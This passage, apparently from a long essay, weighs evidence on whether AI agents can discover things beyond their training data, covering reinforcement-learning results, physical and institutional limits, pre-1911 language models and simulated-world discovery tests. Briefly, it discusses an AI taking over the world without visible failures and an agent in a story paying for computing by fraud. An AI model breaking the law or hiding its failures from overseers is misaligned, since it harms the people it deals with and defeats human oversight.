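Yang then gave four trained models and their base models 128 attempts at each of 1,060 competition problems, each attempt up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) long. The table counts a problem as gained if only the trained model ever solved it, and as lost if only the base model did. The gains are calculated from Yang's figures for the losses and the overall difference in problems solved.

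| Trained model | Pass@1, base model | Pass@1, trained model | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% | 68% | 12 | 33 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% | 72% | 11 | 33 |
| AceReason-7B | 74% | 80% | 22 | 14 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% | 78% | 21 | 22 |

The two smaller models, with about 1.5 billion weights each, have statistically solid crossovers, but the two larger ones do not. The ProRL model evidently lost more competition problems than it gained, despite its long training. This is evidence against the claim in *ProRL* when applied to mathematics, but the claim also covered other subjects.

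The losses were concentrated in a few problems. The base model of ProRL-1.5B solved two problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Yang found that on most of the lost problems, the trained model kept returning to the same wrong answer. On nine of the most stubborn ones from an earlier test, giving the ProRL model 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to start from led to the right answer only 17% of the time. On the other hard problems, the trained models typically succeeded several times as often as before. "Sharpening" is therefore a poor description, because training helped with most hard problems and made the models much worse at a few.

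Yang also trained five versions of one small model, four by reinforcement learning and one by imitating written solutions. After 4,096 attempts at the hardest of 3,000 new problems, the reinforcement learning versions had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, and the imitation version had solved 24 more. In this experiment, recorded data widened the range of problems the model could solve and reinforcement learning slightly narrowed it, the opposite of what the second view would suggest. But the training lasted only about 100 steps, far fewer than the ProRL model received.

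### Problems on which every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning struggles with problems that a model can rarely or never solve. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the successes have an advantage of about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all eight 99.2% of the time.

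Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this with a small number of solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved very rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. They trained it on the teacher's written solutions to about 20 of these, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had never solved, though the totals imply that they failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

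A few examples can thus help a model solve problems that it cannot learn to solve through reinforcement learning alone. But the teacher supplied information from outside the model, and the main comparison does not include a model given only the teacher's solutions, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The method also does not help with problems that no teacher can solve, which are the kind that people looking for a new strategy usually face.

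*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary reinforcement learning, without a teacher. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts also raised pass@256 above the base model's. The study attributes the usual fall in pass@256 to overtraining, which can hide new abilities in the overall score. Yang's separate counts of gains and losses support the idea that an overall score can hide gains.

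This kind of comparison also needs a fresh run of the base model. A problem that the base model solves once in 500 attempts on average can easily land in the "unsolvable" group, yet the model would have a 40% chance of solving it in another 256 attempts without any training. The result from training on the hardest problems is more convincing, because the overall score rose above the base model's.

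Other researchers have looked for new abilities inside the network. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features, or patterns of activity, whose measured contribution to reasoning was close to zero early in reinforcement learning and clearly positive by the end, and concludes that training built them from scratch. But a feature could start contributing to reasoning by putting an old ability to a new use, so the finding does not establish which problems the base model could already solve.

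### Why reliability can matter more than range

Even if reinforcement learning only made models more reliable, it could still let them achieve new things. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a long chain of reasoning rarely succeeds because its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a job has 200 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The whole job succeeds about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the job succeeds 13% of the time. The agent has learned no new kind of step, but it can now complete a job that the base model would not have completed in any realistic number of attempts.

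This matters for open-ended goals because a shop owner has no checker to pick the one good business plan out of 256. If a model would propose an excellent plan once in 100 attempts, and training raises that to once in two, the owner gains almost as much as if the model had learned an entirely new plan from training. The base model must still be able to produce the plan, though, and it is also hard to train a model this way without a checker.

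The evidence on both sides also comes from a narrow range of systems and problems. The models tested by Yue and colleagues and by Yang have at most 32 billion weights, and most are much smaller. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely release the base models, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on them. Nearly all the problems are self-contained and have an answer that software can check. Yang leaves open whether the same gains and losses occur in agents that use tools over many turns and can see what went wrong and try something else.

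## The case that the outside world sets the limit

The arguments about imitation and reinforcement learning concern what an agent can learn. The third view is that the agent's surroundings matter more, and that a far better reasoner in the same position would meet many of the same obstacles. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a well-known version of this view in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He compared intelligence to the pilots in an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. Data, time for experiments and other people's cooperation can run short in the same way, and chaotic systems and the laws of physics impose limits too.

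Amodei expected powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, and to find ways around many obstacles over time. That tenfold acceleration would be enormous, but much smaller than the difference in speed between a computer and a brain might suggest.

### How much anyone can infer from little data

In Yudkowsky's 2008 story "That Alien Message", a humanity far cleverer than ours receives a short signal from the beings simulating its universe. It has years to study each part of the signal and learns enough about the senders to outwit them. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame.

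*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, replies that any set of data supports only a limited amount of inference. If someone has three siblings and reveals only that the first is male and the second female, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third. Evidence changes the odds between two theories only if one predicted it better than the other.

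The same reasoning applies to the apple. At 30 frames a second, an apple released in the first frame has fallen about 2 centimetres by the third. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton's theory are roughly one part in a billion, so the two theories' predictions for the apple's position differ by less than the width of an atom, which is too little for a webcam to show. A superintelligence might think of general relativity, but the three frames would give it no reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's.

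Yudkowsky claimed only that the theory would be among the hypotheses under consideration, and he allowed that Newton's might rank higher. The calculation doesn't refute this weaker claim, but the claim also matters much less, because countless other theories fit three frames equally well and the superintelligence would need more evidence to choose between them.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* also argues that data can contain an answer that is still infeasible to compute. For example, a map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through 200 cities, but the number of possible routes has more than 370 digits, so no computer could check them all. This example is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points, using methods that rule out most routes without checking them. Some problems probably have no such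 shortcut, but it is hard to know in advance which ones.

The post's most useful point for current agents is that intelligence consists largely of stored abstractions, so a superintelligence that knows nothing about the world is impossible. A pretrained model is in a much better position than the watcher of the apple. An agent that has read thousands of accounts of retailing can learn something from a week of till receipts that a newcomer might need a year to notice. However much it has read, though, it cannot learn that a rival plans to open across the street if nothing it can see depends on that plan.

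*Limits to Learning*, another forum post, argues that the data for an unprecedented task does not exist until somebody tries it and fails. It makes an exception for games such as Go, where self-play supplies the data. The post concludes that an AI could not take over the world on its first attempt, and that its failures would be easy to notice.

One of the post's own examples counts against this conclusion. The first attempt to land people on the moon succeeded, but engineers had the budget to fail at building rockets until they had enough data, and the astronauts trained in simulators and experimental vehicles. A project can therefore be unprecedented as a whole even if people have rehearsed most of its parts, many of them without attracting attention. How far an agent can go without visible failures depends on how well its plan divides into parts that it can test separately.

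### Why better measurements add little to a forecast

Chaotic systems are hard to predict even with plentiful data, because a small error in the starting measurements grows exponentially. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An initial error e grows to e × 2^(t/2) after t days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches some size E, which takes t = 2 × log₂(E/e) days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides e by 1,000, which extends the useful forecast by 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days.

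| Improvement in precision | Extra days of forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 |
| 1,000 times | 20 |
| 1 million times | 40 |
| 1 billion times | 60 |

Real weather is probably harder to predict than this, because errors at the scale of a single cloud grow much faster than errors at the scale of a storm. Extra reasoning helps only if it leads to better measurements or a better model of the atmosphere.

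Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, applies the same reasoning to intelligence in general. He argues that uncertainty accumulates until more computing power no longer helps, and that this limits anyone's ability to make intelligent decisions (quoted in Kaj Sotala, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, 2016).

The step from prediction to decisions is the weak part of the argument, because an agent can often act well without a precise forecast. A shopkeeper can stock umbrellas for April knowing roughly how many days will be rainy but not which ones, and can order more when the short-range forecast changes. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, the revised version of Sotala's paper, cites a similar observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that although poker and warfare are very uncertain,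 the best moves still reliably improve the chances of success.

### Experiments, money and materials

An agent that cannot predict the result of a change can test it, but testing takes time. Suppose a shop has 100 visitors a day, 20% of whom buy something, and the agent wants to know whether a new display would raise that share to 22%. By a standard rule of thumb, a reliable test needs about 16 × p(1 − p)/d² visitors for each version, where p is the average share who buy and d is the difference to detect. With p = 0.21 and d = 0.02, each display needs about 6,600 visitors, so testing both would take more than four months.

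A superintelligence running the same test would need the same number of visitors. It might start with a better guess, measure something more informative than whether people buy, or decide that the question isn't worth four months. It could also run the test in 100 shops at once and finish in less than two days. But if each shop cost the $100,000 that Luna received, 100 shops would cost $10 million, and each would need a lease, stock and staff.

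Money and time can substitute for each other, but only up to a point. A laboratory can buy more incubators, but the cells in each one take just as long to grow, even if an AI runs the laboratory. Some materials, including the chips that AI research itself depends on, can also be scarce at any price in the short run. An agent that begins with little capital has to earn or borrow the rest, so its growth depends on the returns from its first projects and on whether anyone will lend to it.

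### People and institutions that must agree

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how people and institutions slow AI down. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to change the world in a similar way, over decades.

*Lab vs. Life* describes four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and then organisations, laws and habits change to make full use of them. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates the stages with language models, AI code editors, individuals who make simple apps with AI, and a future of extremely personalised software. He stresses the large gap between a model and a useful product. Electricity followed this pattern. Factories gained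 little by replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor, and most of the benefit came decades later, when owners rearranged buildings around many small motors.

The later stages also produce knowledge that the earlier ones need. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a research laboratory. If progress depends on seeing how products fail in use, a laboratory cannot replace that experience with reasoning alone. It can get much further on its own if researchers can measure most of what matters with automatic tests.

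The two men have since defended their position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They write that many "speed limits" lie between a new capability and its economic impact, including the need to build products, reorganise work and comply with regulation. They distinguish this from their argument about misuse, which relies on society building many separate defences.

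The speed limits apply to how quickly an economy takes up a technology, which is only loosely related to what one agent can do once it is put in charge of a business. Luna did not have to wait for other shops to adopt AI, but it still depended on a landlord, suppliers, employees and customers, any of whom could refuse to deal with it. An agent willing to break the law could avoid some of these refusals. The agent in Gwern's story pays for its computing by fraud, which does not require anyone to change their workflow.

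The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that there are strict speed limits on its progress. The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. People have to learn to use a tool, and a firm has to rebuild its procedures around it. A system that can do a whole job might fit into firms' existing procedures for hiring employees and contractors. It could also do some of the reorganising itself, though regulators and courts would still move at their own pace.

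### How much room is left above human level

All these limits could be real and still be far above anything people have reached. If one of 1,024 batches of food is contaminated and a laboratory can test any mixture of samples, testing the batches one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. No reasoner can guarantee an answer in fewer than 10, because each yes-or-no result can at best halve the possibilities. Testing a mixture of samples from half the batches, then from half of the remaining suspects, and so on, takes exactly 10 tests, which is still about 50 times faster than testing one at a time.

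Sotala makes this argument about prediction. He accepts that no AI could make a single plan that allows for every possibility, but sees no reason to think people are close to the limit. His main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in which volunteers forecast political events. The contest measured accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A forecast of 80% for an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)², or 0.08, and always answering 50% scores 0.5.

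In the first year, the best participants, called superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. The superforecasters improved to 0.07 by the end of the second year, although some of the improvement may reflect easier questions. They were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, and Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors than everyone else. Tripling the range of a forecast therefore did not require the exponential increase in effort that the argument from chaos might suggest.

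But Sotala also notes that the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance for events three to five years away. The contest shows that some people are much better than others at predicting events up to about a year away, but it doesn't show how far a machine could surpass the best of them. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction can be tested directly, unlike most claims in this dispute.

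Sotala expects an AI to have an advantage because people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps. A machine could follow many more, with a separate process investigating each sub-question and a main process combining the results. He also points out that how predictable a subject is depends on who or what is predicting it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until modern meteorology gave forecasters something to measure and a theory to apply.

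A related dispute is whether extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. *Limits to Learning* argues that it does, and asks readers whether they would prefer an IQ of 200 or immediate access to the next fifty years of research papers. Sotala cites a long-running study of exceptionally able young people. About 1% of the general population earn a patent, compared with 3.8% of the lowest quarter of the ablest 1%, 7.5% of the highest quarter, and 19% of a group selected for ability at one in 10,000. Returns evidently do not stop within the human range. However, these people worked in existing laboratories and companies, so their success does not show that intelligence can replace equipment, money or colleagues.

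Sotala became more cautious as he revised the paper. In the abstract of the 2016 preprint, he called it plausible that AI systems could become dominant within days or weeks, but in the later version's abstract he says only that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence. In both versions, his central picture is of an AI that keeps revising its plans and adapts faster than its opponents, as a strong chess player does without having worked out the whole game in advance.

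### Speed, copies and parallel work

An agent could also gain an advantage by thinking faster or running many copies, even if each copy reasoned no better than a person. How much this helps depends on how much of the project is thinking. Suppose people spend six months of a ten-month research project thinking and four months waiting for experiments. An agent that thinks 100 times faster would finish in just over four months. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 2.5 times faster, because the four months of waiting would remain.

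This calculation assumes that the experiments stay the same. An agent with more time to think between experiments can choose better ones, as the tester who mixes samples does, and may need fewer. It can also find existing data that answers its question. Sotala argues that recordings of human behaviour would let an AI test its predictions about people without meeting anyone, as chess students guess a grandmaster's next move and then look it up. He thinks mathematics and software security would also need little contact with the outside world, but physics would probably need new experiments. An agent free to choose its own route to an open-ended goal could therefore start with the fields that involve the least waiting.

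Running many copies of an agent helps most when a job divides into independent parts. A thousand copies can negotiate with a thousand suppliers in an afternoon, which no human manager can do. Copies help less when they compete for the same customers or capital, or when each step depends on the result of the one before. A five-year trial of a preventive drug takes five years, however many copies work on it. An agent that reasons well might find an early sign in the blood that predicts the outcome, but someone would first have to show that the sign is reliable, using patients whose outcomes are already known.

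## Whether models can discover what their training data lacks

Researchers can test the disagreement between the first two views by training a model only on what people knew before some discovery, then seeing whether the model makes the discovery itself. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at an AI summit in New Delhi. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), he suggested training an AI on all human knowledge up to 1911 and checking whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said current systems solve only existing problems and do not generate hypotheses of that calibre.

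The cutoff year affects what the model has to discover. Zahavy doubts that a language model could have thought of the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. But Einstein published that idea in 1907 and returned to it in a 1911 paper, so a model with the full record up to 1911 could read it. The model would then have to find the equations, which Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a version that stops at 1901 and asks for the work Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. This version is a better test of whether a model can arrive at a new principle, although the model would also lack measurements from 1902 that Einstein used in his 1905 paper on light.

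According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that Einstein was so exceptional that the test sets a standard for superintelligence. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it. A pass would be strong evidence for the second view, but a model that failed might still find the smaller new ideas that a laboratory or shop needs.

### Models trained only on old text

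*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a current model to pretend it is 1911 does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. Researchers therefore train models from scratch on old text.

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has about 3.3 billion weights. Hla trained it on 22 billion tokens of text, nearly all from before 1900, and then on physics texts. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* reports that one version then went through fine-tuning on 32,489 pairs of prompts and replies, and reinforcement learning on physics problems. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports that a version trained this way scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and that a later version did better. The score can rank versions, but it can't show that any derived a new theory, because many half-right answers could produce the same score as a few fully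 right ones.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, talkie-1930, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. That data may include newspaper coverage of relativity from the 1920s, so the model cannot be used for Hassabis's test. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether it can rediscover later ideas, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and a 1935 helicopter patent, but they do not report trying this.

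They did test whether models trained on such text could learn to program. They showed the models a few example functions in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the web, though results improved slowly with model size. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the model was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This goes slightly beyond copying, because the model had to use the fact that decoding reverses encoding.

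Levine and colleagues also measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, in bits per byte of text. Surprise is higher when the model gives the actual words a lower probability. It increased for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This measure needs careful interpretation, because *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cutoff, found that surprise at later events also rose in models without that cutoff, including one whose training collection contained the test text. Also, nobody could deduce most historical events from earlier books, so a model's surprise at them is weak evidence of its ability to discover a scientific law.

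### How later knowledge gets in

A tiny amount of later text can spoil such an experiment. If 0.001% of GPT-1900's 22 billion tokens came from later physics books, the model would have been trained on about 220,000 tokens of them, several times the length of Einstein's popular book on relativity. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* acknowledges that Hla's standard base model includes some text from after 1900, and describes a separate version without it. Another version's physics training used texts from up to 1905. By then Planck had published his work on fixed amounts of energy, and Hendrik Lorentz had published much of the mathematics of special relativity, so that version might simply reproduce these ideas from its training data.

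The errors can arise when a library catalogue gives the wrong date for a book, or when a modern editor has added an introduction and footnotes to an old one. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, yet talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and has information about the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that writes "Digitized by Google".

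Modern knowledge can also leak in when a model is trained to answer questions. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to grade talkie's answers during reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour. An earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists after this training. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem in their model, TypewriterLM, by allowing only answers that used words from a pre-1913 source document, plus a short list of common function words. But a grader trained on texts about relativity could still leak it without any modern words, by giving higher marks to answers that happen to lean towards it.

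The experimenters also know the answer. If they give the model exactly the observations that turned out to matter, they have done part of Einstein's work for it. If someone then reads a thousand replies and picks the one that resembles relativity, they have supplied the evaluation that Sutton says imitators lack.

### Why a failure would settle little

All these models are weak. Luo and colleagues gave several of them multiple-choice science questions from school tests, on which guessing scores about 25%.

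| Model | Text from up to | Weights | Amount of text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | Trillions of tokens | 77.4% | 51.6% |

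On the harder questions, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing. Some of the questions unfairly test models trained on older text about things that did not exist in 1900. Levine and colleagues found that removing such questions roughly halved the gap in knowledge between talkie and a modern model of the same design. Talkie is still far behind the leading systems. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark on representing the past, it scored 22.6 on knowledge questions and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2, though Gemini could draw on later histories.

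People who hold either view would expect GPT-1900 to miss relativity, on the first view because no imitator could find it and on the second because this particular model can't do school science. A failure therefore gives no reason to move from one view to the other.

There is not enough old text to train a bigger model well, which would be the obvious remedy. A common rule of thumb from 2022 is to train on about 20 tokens of text per weight. By that rule, 260 billion tokens are enough for a model with 13 billion weights, which is talkie's size, and a trillion tokens would be enough for one with 50 billion. Developers can repeat the text, as Luo and colleagues did about two and a half times, but repetition eventually stops helping. The text is also full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as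 models trained on human transcriptions of the same books, and that simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

The supply is narrower still because talkie's text is almost all English, while Einstein and Planck published mainly in German. Other languages would add more text and more physics, but some have much less text available. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), for example, describes a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918.

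Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which answered Chollet's question about steel and feathers incorrectly. A cutoff of 1905 would leave less text. Reinforcement learning could in principle improve such a model, because a proof checker can grade mathematical answers without revealing any physics, but nobody has shown by how much.

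### Invented laws of nature

Researchers can also keep an answer out of the training data by inventing it. For *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) built five simulated worlds for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research. The worlds covered physics, chemistry, ecology, genetics, and cause and effect. Each had about five rules, and its experiments gave results unlike those on Earth. Rowstron and Chadha have kept the rules secret so that future models cannot learn them in training.

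An agent called Albert had three to six instruments and up to 24 hours to explore each world. Albert splits the work into roles. An explorer takes the first measurements. A theorist then proposes competing hypotheses and experiments to test them, a director picks an experiment, and a technician runs it. These last three steps repeat until the director thinks the theory is complete or time runs out. Another role condenses older records when they are about to overflow the model's context window. As with the shop agents, whatever Albert learns as it works is stored only in its records.

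With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of chemistry and all but one of the causal relationships. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found all the causal relationships but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and there were some that no model found. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

Rowstron and Chadha wanted to test the claim that models can find only simple derivations of rules they have already seen, however many instruments they have. The results count against it, because the models found rules that nobody had written down where the models could read them. But because the rules are secret, outsiders can't judge how strange they are. For example, a law in which gravity weakened with the cube of distance would be false on Earth, but anyone who knew the real inverse-square law could easily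 propose it. Unlike Einstein, Albert also started with the information that there were rules to find and with instruments suited to finding them.

The scoring was also generous. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. Like pass@k, this is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, but a single run would usually score lower.

In a second experiment, Albert had to mix 40 ingredients to make the best possible material. Its measurements were noisy, and it lost points for every experiment after the first 15. When Rowstron and Chadha let the models write their own analysis programs, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average, but it ran about 159 experiments, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. Neither writing programs nor remembering useful strategies from earlier runs automatically helped much. Some models wrote elaborate search programs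 that the computer could not finish running. An agent that can discover things by experiment therefore also needs to judge which experiments are worth running, and models differ a great deal in this.

Rowstron and Chadha did not deduct points for false rules, so a model that listed three true rules and ten false ones would have scored the same as one that listed only the three true ones. The longer list would be much less useful to anyone who had to act on it.

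### Estimating how much is still unseen

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) offers a theory of how many true and false claims to expect when a model goes beyond its data. The theory begins with an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a shopkeeper writes down 1,000 purchases, and 80 products appear on the list exactly once. Then 80 of the 1,000 purchases were each of a product that the other 999 did not include, so the chance that the next purchase is of an unlisted product is about 8%.

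The same method works for facts. Uzunoglu and colleagues call a fact that appears once in the training data a monofact, and the monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of training examples. This rate estimates the missing probability mass, the chance that the next true statement from the same source is not in the training data.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already used this estimate in 2024 to explain why language models make false statements. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things occur, so if 8% of true statements from a source are new, the model will produce unseen statements about 8% of the time. Kalai and Vempala assumed that the model cannot tell which unseen statements are true. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, almost everything new it says would then be false, making discovery practically impossible.

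Uzunoglu and colleagues relax that assumption by dividing statements into three groups:

- observed statements, which appear in the training data;
- the frontier, made up of unseen statements that the data makes plausible without settling;
- all other unseen statements, which are almost certainly false.

Every statement on the frontier has a probability of being true between two limits, α and β. If the frontier claims a model makes have an average probability γ of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to false claims on the frontier is γ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.1, a user should expect nine false claims for each discovery. A model that makes only claims with an even chance of being true would produce one false claim per discovery, but its discoveries would tend to be small steps from what people already know.

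The theory also limits the total. Let μ be the monofact rate, c the model's calibration error and N the number of training examples. With probability 1 − δ, the expected share of a model's statements that are discoveries is at most

β × (μ + c + √(3 ln(3/δ)/N)).

The last term allows for chance in which examples the training data included. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, 10% of them monofacts, and the calibration error is 2%. Suppose also that no frontier claim is more than 20% likely to be true. At 95% confidence, the last term is 3.5%. The bound is then 20% × (10% + 2% + 3.5%), so at most about 3.1% of the model's statements should be discoveries.

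A companion theorem gives a minimum discovery rate. With the same figures, this minimum is about 0.07% if every frontier claim is at least 5% likely to be true and half of the model's unseen statements fall outside the frontier. The maximum is nearly fifty times as large. Uzunoglu and colleagues also acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate, so the formulas are more useful for showing what discovery depends on than for predicting its rate.

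### Tests on materials and DNA

The formulas imply that more monofacts should allow more discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on datasets of equal size with monofact rates from 0% to 100%.

In the materials experiment, the researchers trained the models on the November 2024 version of a database and tested them on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. A model received the chemical elements, the desired properties and the positions of the atoms, but not which element was at each position, and had to give the exact formula. Here a monofact was a combination of elements that occurred only once in the training set. The models trained first on 10,000 examples and then on 4,000 more that included reasoning written by Claude Opus 5.

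After both stages, gpt-oss-20b found the right formula within 16 attempts for 21.3% of the test materials when the training set contained no monofacts. This figure rose to 22.5% when monofacts made up half the training set and 27.8% when they made up all of it. Without the positions of the atoms, the figure rose from 13.9% to 20.6%, so the gain did not depend on having them.

In the genomics experiment, the models had to name the single edit to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would change its activity by specified amounts in three kinds of human cell. They trained on 20,000 examples and then on 4,000 with reasoning. A sequence counted as a monofact if no other training sequence overlapped it by more than 150 letters. Again, both models found more correct edits as the monofact rate increased, whether they had one attempt or 16.

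Sets with more monofacts usually cover more combinations of elements, so Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether this explained the gain in materials. They built training sets that all had 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations, and discoveries still rose with the monofact rate. Longer reasoning raised the overall success rate but did not remove this relationship. Training on the same examples three or five times removed it, because the model's calibration worsened, particularly where there were many monofacts.

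These results are better evidence for a practical rule about training data than for the theory. Models trained without monofacts still made about three-quarters as many materials discoveries as models trained only on them, so most of the ability came from elsewhere, presumably including pretraining. On the later materials, 98% to 99% of the answers were absent from the training data whatever the monofact rate. Monofacts raised the share of these new answers that were correct, but not how often the model gave them. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that the later materials contain a different mix of elements, and that their bound applies only to the source the training examples came from. On unseen materials from the 2024 database, discoveries and false answers rose together, as the theory predicts.

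The discoveries are also modest. Somebody else chose the elements and properties, and the model had to fill in a formula that chemists had already recorded. But requiring an exact match makes the test strict in one respect, because a different material that met all the requirements would count as a failure.

### An agent that tests its guesses

The upper bound is tightest for a model that imitates the frequencies in its training data. Reinforcement learning can move a model away from those frequencies by rewarding plausible new claims over familiar ones, which increases the calibration error c and loosens the bound. In the example above, if a model generated only statements about the frontier, up to 20% of them could be discoveries, instead of 3.1%.

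Testing makes a much bigger difference. The theory covers the claims a model generates, but an agent can check a claim before anyone relies on it. Suppose an agent makes 100 frontier claims, ten of them true, and has a test that passes 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. On average, 9 true claims and 4.5 false ones pass, so the ratio of true claims to false ones rises from 1:9 to 2:1. If the agent repeats the test on the claims that passed, and the errors are independent, the ratio rises to 36:1.

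Albert could do this because its experiments ran inside a computer. A shopkeeping agent with the same hit rate would need to try ten plans, on average, to find one that works. If each trial took four months, like the test of a new display, and the agent could run only one at a time, the search would take more than three years. The exchange rate therefore matters most where tests are slow or expensive, which is also where the limit lies according to the third view.

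Test results are new data too. When a hypothesis fails, the agent can treat similar ones as less likely and their rivals as more likely, so its tenth guess can be much better than its first. The theorem applies to a fixed set of training data, so it does not describe this process. We could apply it again after each experiment, but its limits would change as the agent learned.

Mathematics falls outside the theory for another reason. Uzunoglu and colleagues exclude from the frontier claims that the data already settles. Axioms in principle settle a theorem's truth before anyone proves it, although finding the proof may take centuries. Discoveries that models make with a proof checker are of this kind, and the number of facts that appeared once in the models' training data does not limit them.

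## New results in mathematics, programming and science

By late 2026, researchers had tried agents on many unsolved problems, and the agents had done much better on those with a reliable checker.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs, in May 2025. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a scorer, a second program that runs any candidate and returns a number. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

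1. Software picks a high-scoring program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few different ones for ideas.
2. A language model reads these programs and their scores and proposes a change to the code.
3. The scorer runs the changed program, beginning with quick tests so that hopeless candidates cost little.
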